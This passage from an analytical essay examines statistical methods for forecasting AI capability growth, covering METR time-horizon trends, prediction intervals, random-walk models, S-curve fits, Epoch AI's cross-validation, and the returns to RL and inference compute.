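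Measurement error also affects the forecast less when the window is long. Suppose the March 2026 correction lowers the newest horizon by 20%, leaves the oldest unchanged, and lowers those in between in proportion to the time since the oldest. With a two-year window, the correction cuts projected two-year growth by 20%, from 302-fold to 242-fold. With a seven-year window, it cuts that growth by only about 6%. The starting level is 20% lower in both cases, so the final forecast from the short window falls by 36%. METR calculated its January doubling times before the correction, so the 88.6-day figure is probably a little too short.

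METR's post on the limits of the time horizon still supports the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every six to seven months and reaches one month in 2030. The tasks span about a factor of 10,000 in length, so errors in the human completion times should make little difference to a slope fitted across the whole range. But for most of the longer tasks, those times are estimated rather than measured. The post reports a warning from one of the author's colleagues that if these estimates are systematically wrong, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

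The long-run slope is a better default, but I would still give the post-2024 slope some weight. It is too steep for the 20% correction to explain, and it has a plausible cause.

### The ordinary regression band

Suppose we fit a straight line by least squares to n points, where y is the logarithm of the horizon and x is the date. The textbook prediction interval for a new model at date x is:

ŷ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

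Here ŷ is the value on the line, s is the typical scatter of the points around it, and x̄ is the average date. The multiplier t depends on the number of points, n, and the probability with which the interval should contain the new value. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new model's scatter, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows with the square of the distance from the average date, so the band widens on either side of that date.

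For example, suppose there are twelve models spread evenly over two years, with a scatter of half a doubling, and the forecast is for two years after the last one. The forecast date is then three years from the middle of the data, so the square root is 1.73. For an 80% interval, t is 1.37. The band is therefore ±1.37 × 0.5 × 1.73, or 1.2 doublings, a factor of about 2.3 in each direction. Around a central estimate of 302-fold growth, it runs from 133-fold to 687-fold.

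This range excludes the central forecasts from both of the longer windows. The formula measures how well the points determine a line, assuming the trend is straight and continues. It doesn't account for picking the wrong years or for a bend in the trend, and in a series this short, those omissions matter more than anything the formula includes.

### Why record-setting models are not independent

The formula also assumes that each point scatters around the line independently of the others. Forecasters usually fit the line only to AI models that set a record at release, and these points are far from independent.

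Successive models from one company share data, code, staff and often a pretrained model, so if one is above the line, the next probably will be too. All the models are also tested on the same tasks, so if one task's length is measured badly, the error affects several models at once. METR notes that sharing tasks makes comparisons between models a little more precise than their separate error bars would imply. It helps less with fitting a trend line, because an error shared by all the recent models doesn't average out.

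If neighbouring points have a correlation of 0.5 that fades steadily with distance, a standard correction puts the variance of an average at about three times what it would be for independent points. Twelve models then carry about as much information as four. Applying the same factor to the uncertainty in the line's height and slope widens the band in the example from a factor of 2.3 to about 3.5. Raising t to reflect the smaller effective sample would widen it further.

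Selecting records also biases the estimates upwards. When several equally capable models are measured with error, the one that sets the record probably had a favourable error. If the errors are normally distributed, the top score among four equal models is on average about 1.0 standard deviation too high, and among ten about 1.5. If developers release more competing models each year, this bias grows and adds a little to the slope.

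A record can't fall, either. A slow year adds fewer points, and a model that doesn't beat the record is left out, so the line looks smoother than the underlying progress. One partial remedy is to note the best horizon available on the same date every year, including years when it didn't change, and work with the annual changes.

### A random walk with drift

Annual changes are the starting point for a different model. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by an average amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock:

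yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

In a regression, a good year has no effect on the next one, so if a breakthrough puts AI six months ahead of the trend, the forecast still returns to the old line. In a random walk, the gain persists, and the forecast starts from the new position.

The forecast for h years ahead is the latest value plus h times the average annual change over the past m changes. That average is just the last value minus the first, divided by m, so only the two end points affect it. For independent shocks with a standard deviation of s a year, the variance of the forecast error is:

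s²(h + h²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second comes from not knowing the drift exactly. The two terms are equal when h equals m, which means the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back.

For a two-year forecast, seven annual changes give a variance of 2.57s² and two annual changes give 4s². The longer record narrows the band by only a fifth, because most of the uncertainty comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. It has a larger effect on how well we know s. Since s is itself an estimate, the error follows Student's t distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution when data are scarce. The expected squared error is:

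s²(h + h²/m) × (m − 1)/(m − 3)

The formula has a finite value only when m, the number of annual changes, is greater than 3, and the two years or so since reasoning models appeared provide only about two. An interval can still be calculated, but it is very wide. With m = 2, an 80% band for two years ahead extends 6.2 times s in each direction. Even if s were only 0.3 in natural logarithms, that would be a factor of more than six.

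Splitting the two years into quarters gives eight changes instead of two, which improves the estimate of s if the quarterly shocks are independent. The uncertainty about the drift stays the same, because it depends on the length of the record and not on the number of points in it. Even data on twenty models released in those two years would not reduce the uncertainty about the annual growth rate.

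### How well the random walk has worked

Farmer and Lafond tested their method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from past dates using only the data available then. They collected cost data for 66 technologies and kept the 53 with statistically significant improvement, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many chemicals. From each possible starting year, they fitted the latest five annual changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

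The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as the version with independent shocks implied. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so Farmer and Lafond let each year's change include a share θ of the previous year's shock. The term h + h²/m in the variance then becomes:

[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(h + h²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

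A value of θ = 0.63 matched the errors well. Estimates from the individual series averaged about 0.25, too low to explain the errors. Farmer and Lafond think these series are too short to estimate θ reliably, so they used one value for every technology.

When Farmer and Lafond compared windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 annual changes, forecast errors fell as the window grew, about as they would if the underlying growth rates were constant. This is the best evidence I know of for preferring a long window in general. It doesn't prove that longer windows are better for AI, where there is a known change in method. But many of the technologies in the sample also had changes in method, and the older data still helped.

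The test somewhat favored the method because Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 improving technologies using each technology's full history, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The 13 they dropped include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Someone choosing promising technologies in advance would have picked some that later stalled. Even in this sample, progress more than a decade ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias.

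Replacing time with another input may not provide much of a check. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested Wright's law the same way. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In the vast majority of cases, the law's forecast errors had the same sign as the time trend's and were similar in size. By analogy, if projecting AI performance from compute gives the same answer as projecting it from time, a forecaster should not count the two results as independent confirmations.

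### A two-year band worked through

The cost of sequencing a human-sized genome is a good example because it fell quickly and the series is short. Farmer and Lafond use 13 annual observations, which give 12 yearly changes. The natural logarithm of the cost changed by an average of −0.84 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.83.

1. The central forecast for two years ahead is −0.84 × 2 = −1.68. Cost falls by a factor of e^1.68, or 5.4.
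2. The variance factor is 2 + 4/12 = 2.33. Its square root is 1.53, and multiplying by 0.83 gives a standard error of 1.27.
3. For an 80% interval with 11 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of changes), the t multiplier is 1.36. The band is therefore ±1.73.
4. Adding and subtracting this gives a range from −3.41 to +0.05, or from a 30-fold fall in cost to a 5% rise.

With θ = 0.63, the variance factor increases from 2.33 to 3.36, and the range runs from a 43-fold fall in cost to a rise of almost 50%. The adjusted formula is only approximate for so few observations. A technology whose cost had more than halved in a typical year could plausibly have become more expensive over the next two years.

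AI might be similarly volatile. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the annual rate of improvement. METR's doubling time of 196.5 days is an improvement rate of 1.29 a year in natural logarithms, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.0. The 80% band around 13-fold growth then extends from 1.6-fold to 106-fold, assuming six annual changes, a normal multiplier of 1.28 and no allowance for runs of good or bad years.

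I would treat this as a rough outer range rather than a forecast. The horizon has been growing faster than any technology in the sample improved, so the relation is being applied beyond the data behind it, and a cost in dollars may behave differently from a score on software tasks. METR's series may really be less volatile. Still, the range includes the 48-fold forecast from the 2023 window and excludes the 302-fold one, which gives a reasonable amount of weight to a single two-year burst of progress.

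### Equally good scaling laws can diverge

Scaling laws have the same problem when extrapolated, even though researchers can train as many small models as they can afford and control how each one is trained.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for all the curves that fit a given set of training runs almost equally well. They call the existence of many such curves the Rashomon effect, a term from statistics for models that fit the same data but imply different explanations of it. Their program divides the possible values of the floor, amplitude and exponent into boxes and calculates the smallest fitting error any curve in each box could have. If that error is larger than that of the best curve found so far, the program discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the test on each part. Unlike the usual method, which starts from a grid of guesses and keeps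 the best result, this search guarantees that it has not missed a much better curve.

In a synthetic example, two curves had fitting errors within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the compute range of the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6. Mlodozeniec and Frei then took four real sets of training runs, including those for Llama 3, and looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's curve. At a similar distance from the data, these compute estimates differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that range came from poor fitting, because the standard method's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum.

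These factors look less alarming when converted to loss. With the compute exponent of 0.18 from the refitted Chinchilla law, 74.6 times the compute cuts the reducible loss by a little over half. For a model of Chinchilla's size, that is about 0.09 out of a total loss of 1.97. A 300-fold increase in compute would also take about three and a half years if compute grew five times a year. The ambiguity matters more for estimating the compute needed to reach a particular loss than for forecasting the loss of the next model.

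Most of the difficulty comes from estimating the floor. Zhao and Ren note that uncertainty about the exponent widens a forecast's error band in proportion to the forecast's logarithmic distance from the data, and that estimating the floor adds further uncertainty tied to the other two parameters. A low floor with a small exponent can produce almost the same curve over the measured range as a high floor with a larger exponent, and only much larger runs will distinguish the two.

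Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, show this with real models. They fitted separate scaling laws to independent samples of 128 training runs each, using models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed closely near the data but diverged farther out, because the estimated floor varied greatly from sample to sample. They conclude that such estimates aren't reliable until the loss has begun to level off.

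More careful experiments help. Lourie and colleagues found no visible scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each scale. With 64 the law appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. Laws fitted to their small models then successfully predicted the loss of models up to 268 million parameters, about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit. Good data can support a forecast across a roughly tenfold increase in model size but still leave the loss floor almost unknown.

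How the floor is estimated can even change which of two designs appears better. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. Placing them before each processing block worked better at every scale tested. When each design had its own estimated floor, the extrapolated curves eventually crossed, and the other design looked better beyond that point. When the two shared a floor, the curves didn't cross. They chose the design that did better near the tested scales, where the fits were most reliable, and which was also easier to tune.

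## Choosing between straight, accelerating and levelling-off curves

The error bands so far are based on a trend that keeps its shape, so they don't account for the possibility that progress is speeding up or levelling off.

Suppose again that twelve models are spread evenly over two years, with a scatter of half a doubling around a line that rises three doublings a year. A slightly bent curve could also be fitted to them, with growth rising from 2.5 doublings a year at the start of the data to 3.5 at the end. Over those two years, the curve and the line never differ by more than about 11%, and the bend is only about 0.6 times its standard error, so it would not be statistically significant. The gap grows to 38% six months after the last model, a factor of 1.9 after one year and a factor of 4.4 after two. The straight line's 80% band at two years reached only a factor of 2.3 in each direction.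 An equal bend the other way puts the forecast a factor of 4.4 below the line, so the two bent curves fit the past about equally well but give two-year forecasts that differ by a factor of roughly 20.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see coming

People who expect AI progress to level off usually have an S-curve in mind. Its standard form, the logistic curve, is:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, the date when yearly gains start to shrink. At t₀ the curve has reached half its ceiling.

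Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula reduces to exponential growth, K·e^(r(t − t₀)). Early data can't determine the ceiling K and the inflection date t₀ separately, because doubling K and moving t₀ later by one doubling time leaves the early curve almost unchanged. If the horizon doubles every four months, the same early data fit a ceiling of 10 hours or one of 1,000 hours, with the inflection only about 27 months later for the higher ceiling.

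The bend also stays small for a long time. A logistic curve lies 10% below the exponential it started on when it reaches 10% of its ceiling, and 50% below when it reaches half. A 50% gap is about the size of METR's usual error bar, so the slowdown might not show in a single model's result until the curve is halfway up. Results from several successive models would show it somewhat earlier.

This is why METR does not use a logistic trend. Its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports no evidence of slowing so far. It also warns that when the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small differences in the data can produce fits with "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

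### One S-curve for fifteen models

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the ceiling, growth rate and inflection date that minimised the squared error. The best-fitting curve inflected on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

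OpenAI released GPT-5 two months after the fitted inflection, when the curve was already past half its ceiling. METR gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve passes close to that point, its ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours.

The comparison of errors is less impressive than it looks, because METR fits the logarithm of the horizon and Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, so a curve that put it at 8 minutes would be wrong by a factor of two. Putting GPT-5 at 141 minutes instead of 137 would also be a four-minute error, but an error of only 3%. The S-curve fit penalised these errors equally, whereas on METR's logarithmic scale the squared error for GPT-4 would be more than 500 times that for GPT-5. The S-curve therefore had to match only the most recent models closely, and those all come from the period when the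 horizon grew fastest in hours.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different loss functions make the comparison unfair. They also admit scoring every curve on the data used to fit it, which favours curves with more adjustable parameters. They say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. The version in the 2026 programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract still includes this disclaimer.

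Their criticism of METR's evidence is fair. METR's straight line has an R² of 0.98, so it accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but any steadily rising series gives a high R², whether or not it bends. In the twelve-model example, the bend accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation, yet it changes the two-year forecast by a factor of more than four.

### Multiplying S-curves

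The same preprint has a second model, which is more useful for thinking about what comes next. It treats the horizon as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · B(t) · (1 + γ₂ · R(t))

B is the capability of the base model, R is the contribution of reasoning, and the two constants set their sizes. R is zero for models without reasoning. The terms multiply because, as Ge and colleagues argue, reasoning depends on a strong base model and makes that model much more useful.

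They tried three versions, in which B and R were both S-curves, both exponentials or both flexible splines (smooth curves made of joined pieces). The S-curves had the lowest mean squared error, at 204, compared with 512 for the splines and 2,875 for the exponentials. In the S-curve version, base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Reasoning was projected to reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026.

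The exponentials' poor score provides little evidence about AI. If γ₂ is close to zero, the exponential version becomes METR's own curve, which scored 340, so it could have matched that score. It scored more than eight times worse because the fitting program maximised the likelihood of the models' successes and failures on individual tasks instead of minimising the error in the horizon.

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about the product of k successive S-curves with equal growth rates and evenly spaced inflections. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection, keeps growing until the last curve flattens, and then levels off. Someone looking at a logarithmic chart could mistake the long middle stretch for exponential growth and see no sign of the coming plateau.

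The growth rate still falls during that middle stretch. If time is measured so that each S-curve starts with a growth rate of 1, an S-curve grows at a rate of 1 − σ when it has reached a share σ of its ceiling. The growth rate of the product is the sum of these rates, so it starts at k and falls by about 1 at each inflection. With three widely spaced S-curves and an initial doubling time of four months, the doubling time would lengthen to six months, then to twelve, before growth stopped.

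A product of this kind can never accelerate, but METR's trend became steeper after 2024. The fitted model can reproduce the steepening only because of the "1 +" in its formula, which the theorem leaves out. With that term, reasoning has little effect until R is large enough, and then it adds new growth. The theorem does show that successive S-curves can sustain progress for a long time, but the rate stays constant only if new sources start contributing about as fast as old ones fade. Ge and colleagues say METR's extrapolation can be read as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming.

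They list two further weaknesses. Nobody has validated the assumption that the technologies multiply, and two components are very few for a process that also involves data, post-training methods and network design. However, they think there is too little public information to separate these factors.

### What the next models did

Before the preprint came out on 9 February 2026, METR had already published an estimate slightly above the ceiling implied by the single S-curve. The estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its page on 19 December 2025, though the wide error bar also included much lower values. The preprint doesn't include this model. Eleven days after the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon is about 12 hours. METR's downward adjustments still leave it above the implied ceiling. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview followed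 in May, at 16 hours or more.

The two-part model has not failed in the same way. Its forecast diverges from METR's exponential only after about 3 July 2026. By then the best models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure well, so METR's data are not a good test of whether reasoning passed an inflection point in mid-2026.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, lists the Wharton team's forecast among those that predicted a levelling-off too early, along with forecasts for solar power and birth rates. Official forecasters repeatedly expected solar power's growth to level off, but it kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would flatten in countries where theykept falling. Alexander accepts that every exponential must end, but he objects that forecasters tend to put the end at the time they make the forecast.

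That complaint is fair when applied to the single S-curve, which had its inflection in the recent past and failed to predict the next models' results. But we can't learn from a collection of famous mistakes how often early predictions of a slowdown are right. Alexander's own history of the airspeed record includes a real plateau. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved and then reached their limits, and the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next type of engine.

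### Testing curves on later models

A better way to compare curves is to fit each one to the earlier data and see which best predicts the later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for four measures of capability, mostly with data from 2023 onwards. The measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code to solve classification problems.

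Epoch AI compared eight curves:

- a single straight line
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line that may bend once, at a date chosen by the fitting program
- five smooth curves that accelerate, from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date

Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. For the time horizon, it first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured how far the predictions were from later models' results. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the test until the data ran out. It averaged the errors over several forecast lengths, with six months as the main one. Unlike an R² calculated on past data, the score on this test does not improve when extra parameters merely fit noise.

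The separate lines for reasoning and other models did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. This is the best evidence for a trend break in 2024, and it has a plausible cause. Epoch AI cautions that the cause combines several changes, because inference scaling, heavier use of RL and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other.

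Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways to check that its result didn't depend on how it chose models. One version used only record-setting models, another used the main numbered releases of three companies, and two used the best performance available each day. The broad conclusions held in all four. The daily version that draws straight lines between records matters most, because it prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

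WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI says developers have not focused on this setting in recent RL training. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may be limited to tasks that suit RL. Alternatively, WeirdML may have too short a record to show a break in the trend, since it has only about one year of data from before reasoning models.

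The ranking of the curves is less certain than the existence of a break. Epoch AI repeated the comparison with single models or blocks of daily data removed, and counted a curve among the best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. For any one measure, several accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI doesn't claim a precise growth rate. The choice of curve greatly changes the forecast for 2028, because separate lines allow one increase in speed, after which reasoning models improve at a constant rate, while a quadratic or hyperbolic curve keeps accelerating.

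Six months is too short to distinguish these possibilities well. In the twelve-model example, the bent and straight curves differ six months ahead by less than the ordinary scatter of the models. Epoch AI's longest test covers 12 months, but we are interested in two years. Epoch could hardly have tested that properly, because its windows for the time horizon begin in January 2024 and the study appeared in April 2026. That left room for little more than one two-year forecast, which would have begun before reasoning models existed.

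Hindsight also helped the winning curve. In January 2024 there were no public reasoning models to fit a line to, and forecasters outside the companies could not have known they would need one. A forecaster using the same method today would have no separate line for whatever comes after reasoning models.

None of the eight curves has a ceiling. Epoch AI restricted the parameters of the smooth curves so that they can only be straight or bend upwards. The test gives good reasons to prefer a break in 2024 to a single line, but it doesn't compare either one with an S-curve.

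### Four shapes that tie

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), a LessWrong post from February, includes a curve that levels off. Moss used the results on individual tasks, rather than METR's published horizons, to estimate the models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend together. The statistical model allows two tasks that take people equally long to differ in difficulty. The method is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows that range using the data.

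Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law that could bend either way, and a saturating S-curve. Ability in this model corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means that the horizon grows exponentially. All four shapes fitted about equally well, but they gave different dates for reaching a 50% horizon of one month or 125 years.

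| Shape | One month: mean date | One month: 95% interval | 125 years: mean date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | – | Almost never |

The quadratic curve's mean date for reaching a one-month horizon is ten months earlier than the linear curve's and falls outside the linear curve's 95% interval. The difference grows to 31 months for the 125-year horizon. The chance of reaching a one-month horizon by October 2028 is slightly better than even on the linear curve, over 95% on the quadratic curve and close to zero on the saturating curve. Reporting only the linear curve's interval would hide most of the difference between the curves.

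Moss compared the shapes with a leave-one-out score, which measures how well a curve predicts each observation from all the others. This is easier than forecasting because the fit can use later observations to predict earlier ones. Shapes that tie on this score describe the existing data equally well, but they might not have predicted the latest models equally well from older ones, which Epoch AI's method tests.

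The choice of years matters here as well. Moss's main analysis uses only the models that METR had tested on its newer task suite. Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out in the comments that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted the four shapes to all the models. The shapes still tied, but the older models introduced a kink that no smooth curve fit well. Moss had not tried a line with a break, which did best in Epoch AI's comparison.

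Even these intervals are too narrow, because Moss treated the human completion times as exact. A statistician who works with METR added that people had been timed on only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks.

Moss also claimed that METR overstates 80% horizons by about a factor of ten, but this claim is much less well supported. For one recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes, while Moss got about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task and 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length. The statistician also used randomly chosen tasks but got figures about twice METR's, and suspected that noise in the estimated completion times had lowered Moss's. On the linear curve, a one-month horizon at 80% success arrives in February 2029 for tasks of average difficulty and October 2030 for random ones. Choosing between these definitions therefore changes the date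 by 20 months, more than choosing between the linear and quadratic curves does at 50% success.

### The scale can change the shape

Whether progress looks straight or accelerating depends partly on the vertical axis. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the steady line of Epoch AI's index and the exponential rise of METR's horizon show essentially the same trend. If so, "linear" and "exponential" describe the units chosen, and forecasters who argue over which word applies may still agree about what AI will be able to do.

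A bend relative to the past is more informative, as long as it isn't produced by the measuring scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked the scale by refitting METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relation and found it close to a straight line overall but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is only a little harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

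Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curves predicted results on left-out groups of tasks better than the straight relation on all 12 scores they calculated. The gains were largest for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability from all the tasks, without converting it to time, and then rescaled the result, it matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. The flat stretch has therefore had little effect on METR's chart, and models crossing it probably don't explain the apparent acceleration of 2024. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

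The problem could return with longer tasks. If difficulty stays flat between day-long and week-long tasks, steady growth in ability would produce a sudden jump in the horizon. If difficulty rises steeply there, the horizon would appear to plateau. Nobody will know which is true until someone builds and tests such tasks, and this adds uncertainty to every curve that extends beyond the present suite.

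### Letting causes decide between the remaining curves

These studies suggest a procedure for choosing a curve:

1. List the possible shapes before fitting any of them. Include a straight line, a line with a break, a curve that accelerates and one that levels off. Epoch AI had no curve with a ceiling, and Moss had no line with a break.
2. Fit every curve in the same units, with the same measure of error, and score it on later models that it has not seen. Use forecasts as close to two years long as the data allow.
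3. Keep every curve that ties with the best one, or that would win if a single model were missing. A small lead on a short test is a poor reason to discard a curve.
4. Use knowledge of what drives progress to give weights to the curves that remain.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* is a good example of step 4. It estimates that time horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, doubling every 3.5 months, and attributes the speed largely to RL. Once RL takes up a sizeable part of developers' compute, RL compute can grow only about as fast as total compute, so the post predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. It also describes how growth could speed up, if AI systems become useful enough to accelerate AI research.

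A commenter under the post thought the slowdown had already begun, because METR's 80% horizons rose steeply up to o3 and then returned to about their old slope. The 50% horizons showed no such change, and the post's author wanted more data before accepting the claim. Caution seems right, since the careless failures that inflate a model's 50% horizon can also lower its 80% horizon. A forecaster therefore has reason to distrust a bend that appears in only one of the two series.

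The consequences over two years are easy to calculate, starting from a doubling time of 3.5 months.

| Curve | Growth in two years | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to seven-month doublings at once | 11× | RL can no longer grow much faster than total compute |
| Continues with 3.5-month doublings | About 115× | RL and inference scaling keep their pace, or something replaces them |
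| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | About 2,000× | AI systems speed up AI research considerably |
| Levels off | Depends on the ceiling | All current sources of progress fade with no replacement |

The accelerating curve cannot hold for long. If the first doubling takes 3.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 3.5/0.1 = 35 months, after which the horizon would be infinite. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* concludes that METR's own measure doesn't yet support this kind of growth very well, but finds more support in a version that compares AI with how reliably people complete the same tasks. When Moss fitted a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, the data barely changed the range of dates assumed at the start. METR's data neither support nor exclude such a curve, so any confidence in it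 has to come from a view about AI research.

For people who don't trust anyone's account of the causes, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process of unknown origin will probably last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted *a* years, the chance that it changes within the next *b* years is *b*/(*a* + *b*). Counting from 2019 gives *a* = 7, so the chance of a change within two years is 2/9, or 22%. But Alexander says the count should start from the trend's last change of shape. On Epoch AI's evidence, that was the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, about two years ago, which raises the chance to 2/4, or 50%. Both figures cover any change, whether a slowdown or a further acceleration.

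Over two years, the trend will most likely either continue at its recent fast rate or return to its older, slower one. Developers' recent behaviour makes a cause for each plausible. A true ceiling would require several sources of progress to fail together, and sustained acceleration would require AI to speed up research greatly, which these capability trends do not establish. After six months, the two most likely curves would differ by a factor of only 1.8, about the usual error for a single model. After a year they would differ by a factor of 3.3, and several well-measured models should be enough to detect that, provided METR or someone else has tasks long enough to measure them.

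## Working out how much room present forms of scaling have

Whether the fast trend of the past two years continues or the older, slower one returns depends largely on how much further developers can scale RL and inference. For each, a forecaster needs to know how much another tenfold increase in compute would improve performance, and how many such increases developers can afford within two years.

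### What the o1 charts show

The argument over returns began with two charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the September 2024 announcement of the o1 reasoning model. One chart plots how many problems o1 solved at the first attempt on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against the compute used for RL, and the other plots the same score against the compute used to answer. The points rise in a roughly straight line on both. OpenAI concluded that o1 improves consistently with more of either kind of compute, and added that the constraints on this approach differ substantially from those on pretraining.

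The horizontal axis here is logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the cost but adds only a fixed number of points to the score. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that such a chart looks like healthy progress to a reader who hasn't noticed the axis.

In October 2025, Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, compared the two slopes:

1. With 100 times more inference compute, the score rises from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each factor of ten.
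2. With 100 times more RL compute, it rises from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each factor of ten.
3. The RL slope is about half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many orders of magnitude. Going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute.

The last figure, 10,000, comes from treating the slope as exactly half. Dividing 60 points by 16.5 points per order of magnitude gives 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300 times the compute, so 10,000 is a rule of thumb.

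A later OpenAI chart roughly agrees with it. On another version of AIME, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. o1 covered the first three orders of magnitude and its successor, o3, covered the fourth. o1 also needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, as the rule predicts given that o3 had ten times as much RL. Ord found another threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5, but this is weaker support because OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL it used for GPT-5.

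The inference slope seems fairly common. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed nearly the same line on AIME, and several OpenAI models did so on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. For other pairs of model and benchmark, scores rise less with each tenfold increase in inference compute, or stop improving below 80%.

RL and inference also depend on each other. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the model it was probably built from and found that RL gave only a modest gain at equal answer length. Most of the improvement came from the trained model's ability to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. A forecaster who credits all the progress since 2024 to RL compute will therefore overlook the cost of these extra tokens, which customers pay every time they use the model.

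### When RL stops being cheap

Until recently, developers could multiply RL compute without increasing total training compute much. If RL uses r times as much compute as pretraining, then multiplying RL compute by k multiplies total training compute by (1 + kr)/(1 + r).

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total after 10 times more RL | Total after 100 times more RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09× | 2× |
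| 10% | 1.8× | 10× |
| Equal | 5.5× | 51× |
| 10 times as much | 9.2× | 91× |

Ord thinks the step from o1 to o3 may have been in the first row. A chart that xAI showed when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the company was already using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and Ord thinks OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He estimates that RL compute had grown about a millionfold while total training compute no more than doubled, and that another millionfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by about a million.

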